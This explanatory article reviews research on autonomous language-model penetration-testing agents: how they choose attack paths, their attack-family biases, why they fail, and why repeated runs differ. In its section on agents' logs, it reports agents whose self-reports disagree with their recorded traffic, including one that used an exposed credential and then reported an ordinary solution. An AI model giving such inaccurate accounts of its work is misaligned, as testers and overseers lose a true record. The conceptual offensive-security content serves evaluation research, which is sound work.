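# Evaluating autonomous AI hacking agents: how they choose attack paths and why repeated runs differ

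## What does an autonomous attack agent do, and what is an attack path?

In a penetration test, people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find out how an intruder could get in. An autonomous attack agent does this work with a language model in place of the human tester. The model receives a goal, such as reaching a particular machine, and proposes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes another action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gives up, or runs out of time or money.

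### The stages of a penetration test

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and the system's owner agree on rules and goals before anyone touches the system. In discovery, the testers collect information about machines and the services running on them, then compare it with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect, whereas an automated vulnerability scan only reports that a weakness may exist. Reporting happens alongside the other three phases.

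Testers often repeat these phases, because a successful attack may give them only limited access or some new information about the network, which they take back to discovery. NIST writes that penetration testing "leverages minimal access to gain greater access". A foothold is a first position inside a network from which an attacker can go further. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would alone. Newer accounts divide the process into finer steps. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates out privilege escalation (gaining higher rights) and lateral movement (going from one machine to the next).

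Manual testing is slow. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that puts the average test at 80 hours, with some taking several hundred. Cost was one reason NIST thought in 2008 that a yearly test might be enough, and it is also the main argument for automation. But even automated testing does not give a comprehensive evaluation of an organisation's security, a limit of testing that *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) points out. When a tester fails to get in, the result shows only that certain attempts failed, and others might have worked.

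### The agent loop, the model and the scaffold

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) describes an agent's basic cycle as observe, plan, act. The agent observes what it can of the target, plans its next move, calls a tool, reads the output, adds it to its working record and starts again. A run is one complete attempt, from a fresh start until the attempt ends or reaches its budget limit.

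On its own, the language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some authors write "harness"), turns that text into actions and supplies the tools, instructions, memory and limits. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists what the model and scaffold must do together, including handle tool outputs in many formats, keep a strategy coherent over many steps, and decide when to abandon one attack path for another.

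A result for an agent is always a result for a model in a particular scaffold, and it is easy to credit the model with behaviour that comes from the scaffold. For example, a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and Shen and colleagues show a case in which the model recommended a full scan of the target during vulnerability analysis, although the same scan had already been done during information gathering. A scaffold that stores earlier findings and feeds them back can prevent this without any change to the model. Some scaffolds also split the work among several model instances, such as one that plans and others that execute. T Y and Nath single out a system called Cochise because it separates the model cleanly from the environment it works in, so researchers can swap models and hold the rest fixed.

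### Attack paths and attack graphs

An attack path is the series of steps an attacker takes to get from a starting position to a goal. An attack graph shows all such paths through a system in one diagram. Phillips and Swiler described an early version in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). Each node in their graph is a state of the attack: which machines the attacker has reached, with what rights, and what the attacker has changed so far. Each edge is a single action that moves the attack from one state to another. Their program builds the graph from a library of known attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's abilities.

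Jha, Sheyner and Wing made the definition exact in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002). An attack graph is a tuple $G = (S, \tau, S_0, S_s, L)$, where $S$ is a set of states, $\tau$ the possible transitions between them, $S_0$ the states in which an attack can start, $S_s$ the states in which the intruder has succeeded, and $L$ a labelling of each state with the facts that hold in it. An attack is any sequence of transitions that starts in $S_0$ and ends in $S_s$. At the time, professional attack teams drew these graphs by hand, which Jha and colleagues considered impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes. They generated theirs automatically and proved that the result contains every successful attack in the model and no irrelevant states. The proof covers only the model of the network, so any connection the analyst left out of the model is also missing from the graph.

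A small invented network makes the terms concrete. The attacker begins outside, at Start, and wants to reach a machine called Target. From Start the attacker can reach two machines, A and B. Machine A connects directly to Target. Machine B connects only to a further machine, C, and C connects to Target. So there are two routes:

- the short route: Start → A → Target
- the long route: Start → B → C → Target

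Suppose the step into A succeeds with probability 0.9, and the step from A to Target with probability 0.5. On the long route, the step into B succeeds with probability 0.8, and the steps into C and Target with probability 0.9 each. If the steps are independent, the short route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the long one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. An attacker who wants the best odds should therefore go through B, even though the route through A has fewer steps. To account for this, Phillips and Swiler gave each edge a weight, which could represent probability of success, time or effort, and ran an ordinary shortest-path search over the weights. (For probabilities, each step's weight is the negative logarithm of its chance of success, so the route with the lowest total is the most likely to succeed.) Because they knew the weights would only be estimates, they looked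 for all the nearly best paths instead of relying on the single best one.

An attacker at Start can see A and B but cannot tell which of them leads to Target, or that both do. The attacker can see C only after getting into B.

### A script, a planner and a language-model agent

A scripted attacker repeats steps that a person wrote in advance. *COHORT* (2026) describes commercial "breach-and-attack simulation" products as working this way, replaying curated playbooks against a real or simulated network to find gaps in its controls. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) describes the same idea in Caldera, an open-source tool from the research organisation MITRE, where a user can write a linear sequence of attack steps. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) points out that human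 experts have to write the playbooks, and do so again whenever a new threat appears.

In the example network, a script for the short route goes to A and then tries Target. If a defender has cut the link between A and Target, the script stops at A and never tries B. *COHORT* uses this rigidity to test defences. The system changes a network's configuration, replays the same recorded attack and checks whether the attack now gets less far. Because the attack is the same both times, a difference in the result most likely comes from the defence. But the replay does not test the long route.

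A classical planner computes the route from a description of the network and the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) analysed the planning model behind Core Impact, a commercial product that had used such planning since 2010. The model assumes that the network's layout and every machine's configuration are known, that attacks don't change the layout or the configurations, that an attacker never loses access once gained, and that each action uses a machine the attacker already controls to gain control of a new one. Under those assumptions, with one target machine, finding the best plan is the same as finding a shortest path from start to target. Given the complete map of the example network, a planner returns the short route or the long one depending on what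 it minimises. If the defender cuts the link from A and updates the map, the planner returns the long route.

The main weakness is the assumption that the network is known. An outside attacker doesn't have this information, and even the owner of a large network cannot keep track of every machine's configuration. Core Impact therefore scanned the network first and gave the planner the most plausible configuration it could infer. Hoffmann and colleagues had also tried a more realistic model, a partially observable Markov decision process, which represents the attacker's knowledge as probabilities over possible configurations and updates them after each observation. This was computationally infeasible for more than one machine at a time, so they had to break the network into single-machine problems.

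Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018) argued in *Automated Adversary Emulation* that more computing power would not fix this, because the attacker's uncertainty has no fixed bounds. A planner can prepare for a given weakness being either present or absent. But an attacker who collects the login credentials stored on a machine cannot list the possible outcomes beforehand, since they may include accounts the attacker has never heard of. In the paper's formal model, the full problem contains a set of facts $P$, and the attacker is aware of only a subset $F_i$ at time $i$. The attacker can discover some of the other facts only by acting. The attacker therefore usually cannot make a complete plan, and instead chooses the best action now, sees what it reveals, and chooses again.

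That description also fits the agent loop fairly well, although Miller and colleagues had hand-built algorithms in mind. A language-model agent in the example network starts with no map and no preset plan. From Start, it finds A and B and has to choose between them using what it can learn about each. It has no written rule for when to switch, so it may get into A, fail to reach Target and then try B, or it may use its whole budget on A.

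The three attackers differ most clearly when each is run repeatedly. On an unchanged network, a script makes the same moves each time, and a deterministic planner given the same map returns the same plan. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts traditional tools, whose output is mostly predictable, with agents, whose actions come from a non-deterministic policy that is hard to explain before or after the fact. An agent's actions can vary between runs partly because a model usually picks each piece of its output with some randomness.

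### From attack graphs to autonomous agents

Researchers first used planners to find attack paths. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) traces how the attack graphs of Phillips and Swiler led to "simulated pentesting", which restates them as standard planning problems. Researchers then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticized the older method for needing complete knowledge of the network and a new hand-made graph for every system. According to Shen and colleagues, the probabilistic and learning-based work produced reasonable plans but could not carry them out and adjust when a step failed.

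Language models began as advisers to human testers in 2023. In *PentestGPT* (2023), GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions, a human tester carried them out and typed in the results, and GPT-4 suggested what to do next. *PentestGPT* also tested language models on 182 sub-tasks. According to *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), the models did well at single operations, such as configuring a tool or interpreting its output, but badly at multi-step strategies, because they lost earlier context and favoured the most recent information. The PentestGPT system tried to compensate by keeping a tree of open tasks and using separate modules for planning and for detail.

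Papers disagreed about how much the human contributed. The PentestGPT paper states that the tester in its worked example supplied no expert knowledge. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) disputed this, citing a demonstration in which the tester had worked out unaided that a firewall was making a tool fail. It concluded that practical results still needed a human in the process. That conclusion was reasonable in October 2024 but no longer holds.

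Happe and colleagues date the change to 2024 and 2025, when it became easy to let models call tools directly and when models trained to reason at length appeared. A person no longer had to relay commands. More papers followed. The survey by He and colleagues includes two papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts the best-known early result, which comes from experiments with GPT-4 in 2024. The agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws when it received a description of each flaw, and 7% without the descriptions. These figures are still cited, but later models have surpassed them. By April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

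### Which route, and will the agent take it again?

Once an agent can complete an attack on its own, we need to ask which route it takes and whether it takes the same route when run again. These questions did not arise with scripts.

*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study with human testers, shows why the choice of attack path matters. Some participants worked with a language model and others without. Many of those with the model followed similar high-level paths. Two participants without it reached the internal network through a gateway device, but nobody with the model got in that way. Only one participant's model tried the gateway, and it did so because the participant explicitly told it to. An autonomous agent in the same study kept exploring a single web system and finished with 22 valid findings, none of them on internal machines. Despite the number of findings, its report would have misled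 the owner about whether the internal network was reachable.

*Beyond Automation* found that attack paths tend to repeat when the model and its configuration stay the same. Two runs that follow the same broad path can still differ in their individual steps or in whether they succeed, so this finding is consistent with the unpredictability that Happe and colleagues describe.

Route and outcome can also vary separately. In the example network, one agent might go through A in every run but reach Target in only half of them, while another might alternate between A and B and reach Target every time. If the defender cuts the link between A and Target, the first agent will fail in every run, even though the long route is still open.

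## How do agents choose which attack to pursue?

If an agent goes through machine A in every run even though B is also open, it has a habit that one successful test would not reveal. Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in attacks on web applications in *CyBiasBench*. They define attack-selection bias as an agent's tendency to concentrate on a few attack families (broad classes of technique) whatever the prompt. The agents chose their own attacks in 180 of the 630 runs, and in the other 450 the prompt named one family to prioritize.

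### Sorting requests into attack families

Five agents (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1) attacked three targets. Juice Shop is a practice application with many kinds of deliberate flaws, MLflow 2.9.2 is a version of a real machine-learning platform with publicly known flaws, and Vuln-Shop is an application that Lim and colleagues built. Two of the four prompts listed the attack families and two did not. Within each pair, one prompt required a log of every action and the other required only a summary table. Three runs of each combination of agent, target and prompt gave 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 180 free-choice runs.

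The agents' own reports often disagreed with what they had actually sent, so Lim and colleagues ignored the reports and recorded the web traffic. A program with fixed rules then put each request into one of ten families:

- SQL injection: slipping database commands into an input
- cross-site scripting: planting code that runs in another visitor's browser
- command injection: getting the server to run operating-system commands
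- path traversal: reading files outside the permitted folder
- authentication bypass: getting past a login
- insecure direct object references: opening someone else's records by changing an identifier
- server-side request forgery: making the server fetch an address for the attacker
- cross-site request forgery: making a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request
- file upload: placing a harmful file on the server
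- information disclosure: finding pages or files that reveal too much

Requests that matched no rule, mostly ordinary page loads, did not count. To check the categories, three security experts independently labelled a sample of 500 requests. Their average agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the ten categories consistently, but it does not measure the program's error rate.

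The measure also counts requests, not decisions. One decision to start an automated tool can produce hundreds of requests, all in the same family. An agent that relies on such tools will therefore look more concentrated than one that writes its requests itself, even if both made the same number of decisions.

### Measuring concentration

To measure how narrowly an agent attacks, Lim and colleagues used Shannon entropy. If a fraction $p_i$ of a run's attack requests belongs to family $i$, the entropy of the run, in bits, is

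$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose there are only four families. An agent that sends a quarter of its requests to each has an entropy of 4 × (0.25 × 2) = 2 bits, the maximum for four families. An agent that sends 85% of its requests to one family and 5% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.85 × 0.234 + 3 × (0.05 × 4.322), or about 0.85 bits. An agent that uses only one family has an entropy of zero.

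Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used families that would produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret than bits. This number is 4 for the even spread and about 1.8 for the lopsided one. With ten families, the maximum entropy is about 3.32 bits.

The free-choice runs gave these results, with 36 runs for each agent:

| Agent | Most used family, with its share of all the agent's attack requests | Entropy per run (bits) | Families tried per run | Share of the top family within a run | Successful share of requests |
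|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Information disclosure, 25.3% | 2.61 | 7.8 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | SQL injection, 23.9% | 2.38 | 7.2 | 34.5% | 25.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Authentication bypass, 21.6% | 2.20 | 7.7 | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Information disclosure, 31.5% | 1.65 | 4.1 | 50.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SQL injection, 22.7% | 1.12 | 3.1 | 66.6% | 31.7% |

Claude's runs were about as varied as an even spread over six families, and Gemini's as an even spread over two.

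In an average run, Gemini sent two thirds of its requests to one family, yet the family it targeted most across all 36 runs received less than a quarter of the total. This could happen if Gemini focused on one family in each run but chose different families in different runs. An agent that is narrow within a run can therefore still be hard to predict, and someone who watched a single Gemini run could easily be wrong about the next.

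### Does the preference belong to the agent?

If attack-selection bias is a property of the agent, the agent's mix of attack families should change little when the prompt changes. Lim and colleagues compared mixes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of two mixes minus the average of their separate entropies, and is zero when the mixes are identical. The average divergence was 0.038 between prompts for the same agent and 0.054 between agents. They conclude that the agents' preferences are largely stable across prompts.

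That comparison makes the preferences look more stable than they are. Lim and colleagues compared each agent's mix of attacks under each prompt with that agent's own average, but they compared the agents with each other. Distances to a group's average tend to be smaller than distances between its members. Stability also varied widely between agents. When they looked at the four prompts separately, GLM's mix moved by only 0.007, while Gemini's moved by 0.065, which is more than the typical gap between two agents.

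Two other tests give better evidence that the agents differ. In one, Lim and colleagues shuffled the agents' names among runs with the same target and prompt 5,000 times, and none of the shuffles produced a gap between agents as large as the real one. In the other, they trained a classifier to identify which agent had produced a run from its mix of families alone. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and it most often confused Kimi with Claude, the two agents with the broadest mixes.

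The target mattered more than the agent or the prompt. When the same agent moved from one target to another, its mix of attack families changed by 0.217 on average, four times the gap between agents. On Juice Shop, prompts differed more than agents did. Lim and colleagues think this is because Juice Shop has textbook flaws that draw every agent to the same families. They therefore limit their claim to the part of an agent's choice on a given target that prompt wording and success rates don't explain, and they say that an agent has no fixed pattern of choices across targets.

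Each model ran in its own scaffold, such as Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the model or the scaffold produces the preference. Newer versions of several of these models now exist, and their preferences may differ.

### Preference and success

None of the five agents had its highest success rate in the attack family it used most. GLM used authentication bypass most, and 21% of those requests succeeded, compared with 73% of its file-upload requests. Claude succeeded with 44% of its information-disclosure requests and 57% of its object-reference requests.

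GLM would not necessarily have done better by uploading more files. An agent may try a rarely used attack family only where it sees a strong sign of a flaw, which would raise that family's success rate, and further attempts in less promising places would probably do worse. The number of successful requests is also a poor measure of value, since one request that opens an administrator's account may matter more than twenty that each reveal a version number.

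Breadth was no better at predicting success. For four of the five agents, runs with higher entropy were not significantly more or less successful. The exception was GPT-5.2 Codex, which had the lowest success rate and did better in its broader runs (a rank correlation of 0.43). Across all runs, the agent used explained about 56% of the variation in how many families a run tried, but only about 5% of the variation in its success rate. Two agents with nearly the same score can therefore test quite different parts of an application.

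### Steering an agent against its preference

In the remaining 450 runs, Lim and colleagues prompted the agent to concentrate on one attack family. They ran each agent three times on every combination of the ten families and three targets. They measured compliance as the share of attack requests that went to the assigned family. Compliance averaged 64% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 62% for Kimi, 53% for Claude, 47% for GLM and 24% for Gemini.

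Agents complied more when told to use an attack family they already chose often on their own. Across the 50 combinations of agent and family, compliance had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the family's share in the free-choice runs, but no significant correlation with the agent's success with that family. Lim and colleagues call this pattern "bias momentum" and describe the agents as resisting the instruction.

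"Resisting" seems too strong to me for four of the five, because an agent that sends half its requests to one of ten families has mostly followed the instruction.

The correlation may also have a simpler explanation. If an application has few places to try an attack family, agents will rarely try it, whether or not they are prompted to.

With steering, the average success rate fell for all five agents, by 0.8 percentage points for GLM and 13.6 for Gemini. The amount of text the models processed per successful request rose for all five, nearly quadrupling for GPT-5.2 Codex. A tester who wants a particular attack family covered can ask for it, but should check the traffic to see how much of the run the agent spent on it.

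### Failing after finding the right flaw

Choosing the right attack is of little use if the agent cannot complete it. Koyalwar, in *Watching Agents Work*, argues that this is where most failures now happen. Koyalwar works at ProjectDiscovery, a company that makes security-testing tools, and ran Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models against 54 web applications. The agents received no source code and no hints. Koyalwar then read the logs of 54 failures by hand. (The number of failures happens to equal the number of targets, but the two counts are separate.)

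In 46 of the 54 failures, the agent had attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. In one, it had not found the flaw. One agent worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because of a small formatting error. Another read the correct machine name in a file, then sent its requests to a different machine 24 times in a row. A third named the right technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time.

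Koyalwar also reports that the agents rarely surveyed an application systematically before attacking it. In most successful runs, the model looked at one part of the application and guessed the exact type of flaw. The guess was usually right and took less work than a full survey would have. If models choose attacks by recognising familiar patterns, they should all try similar attacks on an application full of textbook flaws, which fits the results on Juice Shop.

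In this vendor's study, a single reader sorted the failures, and nobody has checked whether a second person would sort them the same way. Koyalwar does not explain the seven failures that fall into neither group, or define the "admissible set" from which the 54 came. The count also does not show why the 46 agents could not finish. They may have lacked the skill, or had it and failed to use it in that run. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating these explanations, and the results differed by a factor of about five.

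Koyalwar presented the same work at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2026. Underhill (2026) covered the talk in *BSides 2026* and reported the same 54 targets and totals, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

### Failing to choose well

Other studies attribute more of the failures to planning. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) split a penetration test into stages and scored each one separately, using 346 tasks in 12 scenarios. For each stage, they gave the model the experts' answer to the previous stage so that an early mistake would not lower later scores.

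In a test of attack decisions, nine models rated each weakness in a list from 0 to 4 as the next one to exploit. Experts had rated the same list. Each model's score is the rank correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by the overlap between its top choices and theirs. The models averaged 0.25. A model would get that score if its ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the experts' and its top choices had an overlap of one third with theirs, so 0.25 does not mean that the models made a quarter of the decisions correctly.

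Still, the result was poor, and ranking the weaknesses by their published severity scores did about as well, at 0.245. From the models' written reasoning, Yang and colleagues concluded that the models judged each weakness on its own and overlooked that one attack might have to come before another. But the models were about as weak at execution, and only 26% of the exploits they wrote achieved the intended effect.

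A further experiment shows how much each stage mattered to the final result. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o work through the stages in a fixed order, three times per scenario, and then replaced its answers with the experts' answers, one stage after another:

| Expert answers supplied for | Success rate | Successful runs out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| No stage | 0.31 | 11 |
| Finding weaknesses | 0.50 | 18 |
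| Finding and filtering weaknesses | 0.53 | 19 |
| Finding, filtering and attack decisions | 0.67 | 24 |

Yang and colleagues call attack decisions a major bottleneck, and giving the agents correct decisions added five successful runs. But giving them a correct list of weaknesses added seven, and twelve runs failed even with expert answers at every stage up to the exploit itself. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the researchers supplied the answers. The models range from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

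### When to persist and when to switch

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* looked at planning over whole runs. Two researchers read 200 failed runs from five systems and attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, wrong syntax or missing knowledge. They attributed the other 58% to poor planning and memory. Some agents forgot login details they had found earlier, some committed too soon to one path, and some kept collecting information without ever attacking.

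The study traces these planning failures to a single cause, agents' inability to judge how hard a path will be while they are on it. An agent that cannot tell whether success is three steps away or thirty has no good basis for deciding when to abandon a path. The study proposes a new version of PentestGPT that estimates difficulty from four signals: the number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the record of success on that path, and how much of the model's context window is already full. The model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by about four on average, but it ranked paths from shorter to longer fairly well, so the system uses only the ranking.

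On a set of 13 practice machines, the original version explored 3.2 branches per machine and took 12.4 steps on a branch before switching, while the new version explored 7.8 branches and switched after 5.1 steps. The new version took control of more machines, but it also had better tools and memory, so the switching alone does not account for the improvement.

Switching early can also make an agent abandon the right path, because a hard path to the goal can look the same as a dead end. The only one of the 13 machines that the new version never solved ran an undocumented protocol. The agent found the right service, failed three times, and dropped that branch as too difficult.

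Lim and colleagues also measured how often agents switched attack families, and failure seemed to have little influence. GPT-5.2 Codex switched after 65% of its failed requests and 65% of its successful ones. Claude and Kimi showed almost no difference either, while GLM and Gemini were less likely to switch after a failure than after a success. Streaks of three or more failures in the same family made up 16% to 32% of each agent's requests. Some of that persistence is reasonable, because finding a flaw often takes several failed attempts in the same place.

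An agent facing many targets must also decide where to focus its effort. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark previously called CyberExplorer, placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment without telling agents which were worth attacking. Six models each found between 5 and 11 correct flags, the hidden strings that prove a challenge has been solved. Most probed widely at first and then concentrated on fewer services, but Gemini 3 Pro kept working on more of them and found the most flags.

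These results provide less evidence about target selection than the design suggests. The scaffold scans for services, queues every one it finds and sends a team of agents to each, so the model doesn't decide which targets to visit and mainly influences how long to spend on them. When one agent runs out of budget, another takes over with a summary of what the first one tried. In one set of tests, solved targets needed between one and two agents on average, while dead ends needed about four to nine. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that extra agents repeat failed exploration. However, the stopping rule explains part of the difference, because a team stops as soon as it succeeds and otherwise continues until it reaches a limit.

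### Why the studies disagree

In the example network from the previous section, an agent might get into A, correctly identify the way from A to Target, and spend the rest of its budget failing at that last step. An evaluator could accurately record this as a failure of execution or of planning, depending on whether they ask if the agent found a real way in or if it should have tried B.

Many web challenges contain only one intended flaw, so once the agent is attacking it, only execution can go wrong. In a network of several machines, an agent has more routes to choose from and more information to remember. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* found that better tools fixed 68% of the failures on web tasks of one to three steps. On a practice Windows network where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures remained even with better tools. In a separate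 test with GPT-5.2, better tools raised the success rate on the web tasks from 54% to 68% but did not increase the number of machines taken on the network. Adding the new planner gained one machine, and then adding the memory system gained another. Koyalwar studied only web applications, where these results would lead us to expect a high share of execution failures.

The models also differ. Koyalwar tested models from 2026, while the 200 failed runs came from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Better models may find many of the flaws that earlier models missed, so that most of the remaining failures are in exploiting them. Older agents failed in both ways. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Capabilities to Performance* that agents issued malformed commands, repeated steps and lost context, and that they did worse as tasks needed more steps.

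Differences in scoring may explain much of the rest. Koyalwar counts the agent that read the right machine name and then used the wrong one as a failure to execute, but the scheme for the 200 runs counts losing information found earlier as a planning failure. The agent that kept naming the right technique and doing something else could also be counted as either. When Yang and colleagues scored decisions, they measured agreement with experts rather than classifying failed runs, so a model could lose points for choosing an unusual attack that would have worked.

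The evidence therefore supports the view that recent agents usually find the right flaw on short web tasks and fail at a later step, and that the choice of path matters more as attacks get longer. To test this pattern properly, researchers would have to run the same models on short and long tasks and have several people sort the failures under one set of definitions. The current evidence does not support a single figure for how often agents fail by choosing badly.

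### Do the logs show why an agent chose a route?

Much of this evidence comes from what models wrote while they worked. Koyalwar quotes a model that wrote "this is classic SSRF" (server-side request forgery) before it attacked. The log would look the same whether the model chose the attack because it recognised the pattern, or would have attacked that way anyway and wrote a sentence to match.

The log is incomplete for some models. Koyalwar could read the full reasoning of the open-weight models, but the closed models returned only summaries, which left out most of what the audit needed. Final reports can also be misleading. In one run, the agent already had a working attack when it found an exposed password or key and used that to get the flag. It then reported an ordinary solution without mentioning the credential, so anyone relying on the report would have recorded the wrong route.

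Rani and colleagues tried to make agents' records more orderly by having them label each finding as, for example, an observation or a hypothesis, and name the earlier finding that led to it. These links form a graph of the agent's reasoning as the agent describes it. GPT-5.2 produced 1,569 entries and captured seven correct flags, while DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 120 entries and captured eight, so the longer account did not go with better results.

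Recorded traffic is more reliable for establishing what an agent did, but it doesn't show why. Experiments that change what the agent knows can give some evidence of why. When Yang and colleagues told the models the correct aim of each step, their score for attack decisions rose from 0.25 to 0.50. Asking them to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31. This shows that knowing the aim affected the models' choices, without relying on their own explanations.

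A tester can check an agent's stated reason in the same way. If the agent says it chose A because A runs older software, the tester can run the same version on A and B and see whether the agent still chooses A. The tester needs more than one run of each setup, because the agent might choose differently even if nothing had changed.

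## Why do repeated runs differ, and by how much?

An agent can take a different attack path, or fail where it succeeded before, even when the tester has changed nothing. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, reviewed two years of research and concluded that language models had the skills for the work but lacked reliability. One prototype found different chains of attack when it was run several times against the same test network. They also describe a researcher who gave one model the same prompt 100 times to search for flaws in the Linux kernel. Eight of the runs identified a real flaw unknown to the kernel's developers, so a single run would have had a 92% chance of missing it.

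*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes, measured how often results change when the same hacking task is repeated. Two open models, labelled E and F, made ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag challenges from the InterCode benchmark. In each challenge, the solver has to retrieve a hidden string. Model F solved 45 of the challenges in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same with 39. For about half the challenges, then, a tester could not have learned from one attempt whether the model usually succeeds.

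### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, and software converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the highest scores. In the standard formula, which *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sets out, a token with score $z_i$ has probability

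$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the software uses the scores as they are. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, and at zero the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and at temperature 1 the model picks the first 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. At temperature $T$ the odds become $9^{1/T}$ to 1. At 0.3 they are about 1,500 to 1, so the model picks the first token 99.9% of the time. Two other settings limit which tokens the model can pick. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

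Seah and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on the InterCode challenges. Model E made about 2.4 times as many distinct tool calls, and its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed. The researchers think the models differed because Model F's top-k and top-p settings ruled out unlikely tokens at every temperature, while Model E had no such limits.

Other experiments found different effects on the average score. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), Claude's results on capture-the-flag challenges were stable at settings between 0.2 and 0.8 and rose at 1.0. Yang and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 in the stage-by-stage tests described earlier, and each stage's average changed by at most 0.03, but in those tests an odd choice at one stage could not affect the next.

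An average score also reveals little about variation between runs. A model that solves a different half of the tasks each time has the same average as one that always solves the same half. Yang and colleagues have good evidence that temperature did not affect typical scores in their tests, but this does not show that runs at temperature 1.0 would be as repeatable as runs at 0.2.

### Variation at temperature zero

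The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

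The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model can respond differently to the same prompt because the server's batch size changes. A server handles requests from many users together, and it splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are. The number of other people using the service can therefore alter the rounding in the calculations for one user's answer. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher. A more common explanation is that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each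 time. The lab rejects this explanation for text generation because the same calculation repeated on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change increased the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, in the model-serving software SGLang. SGLang also lets users fix the random draw with a seed to reproduce an answer even above temperature zero.

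These methods require control of the server, which testers don't have when they pay for access to a closed model. They also guarantee the same output only when the input is the same. If a tool's output includes a different time or lists results in a different order, the model's input changes, and its next action may change too.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a paper on agents that build websites, gives an idea of how much variation remains at temperature zero. Two of its set-ups differed only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. Yet on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), the first attempt passed in one set-up and failed in the other. With a second model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

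### How small differences compound

An agent's earlier words and actions become part of the input for its next decision, so one changed word can lead to a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared 60,000 runs by coding agents to find where they diverge. The runs covered 500 programming tasks, three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination. Two runs at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature zero.

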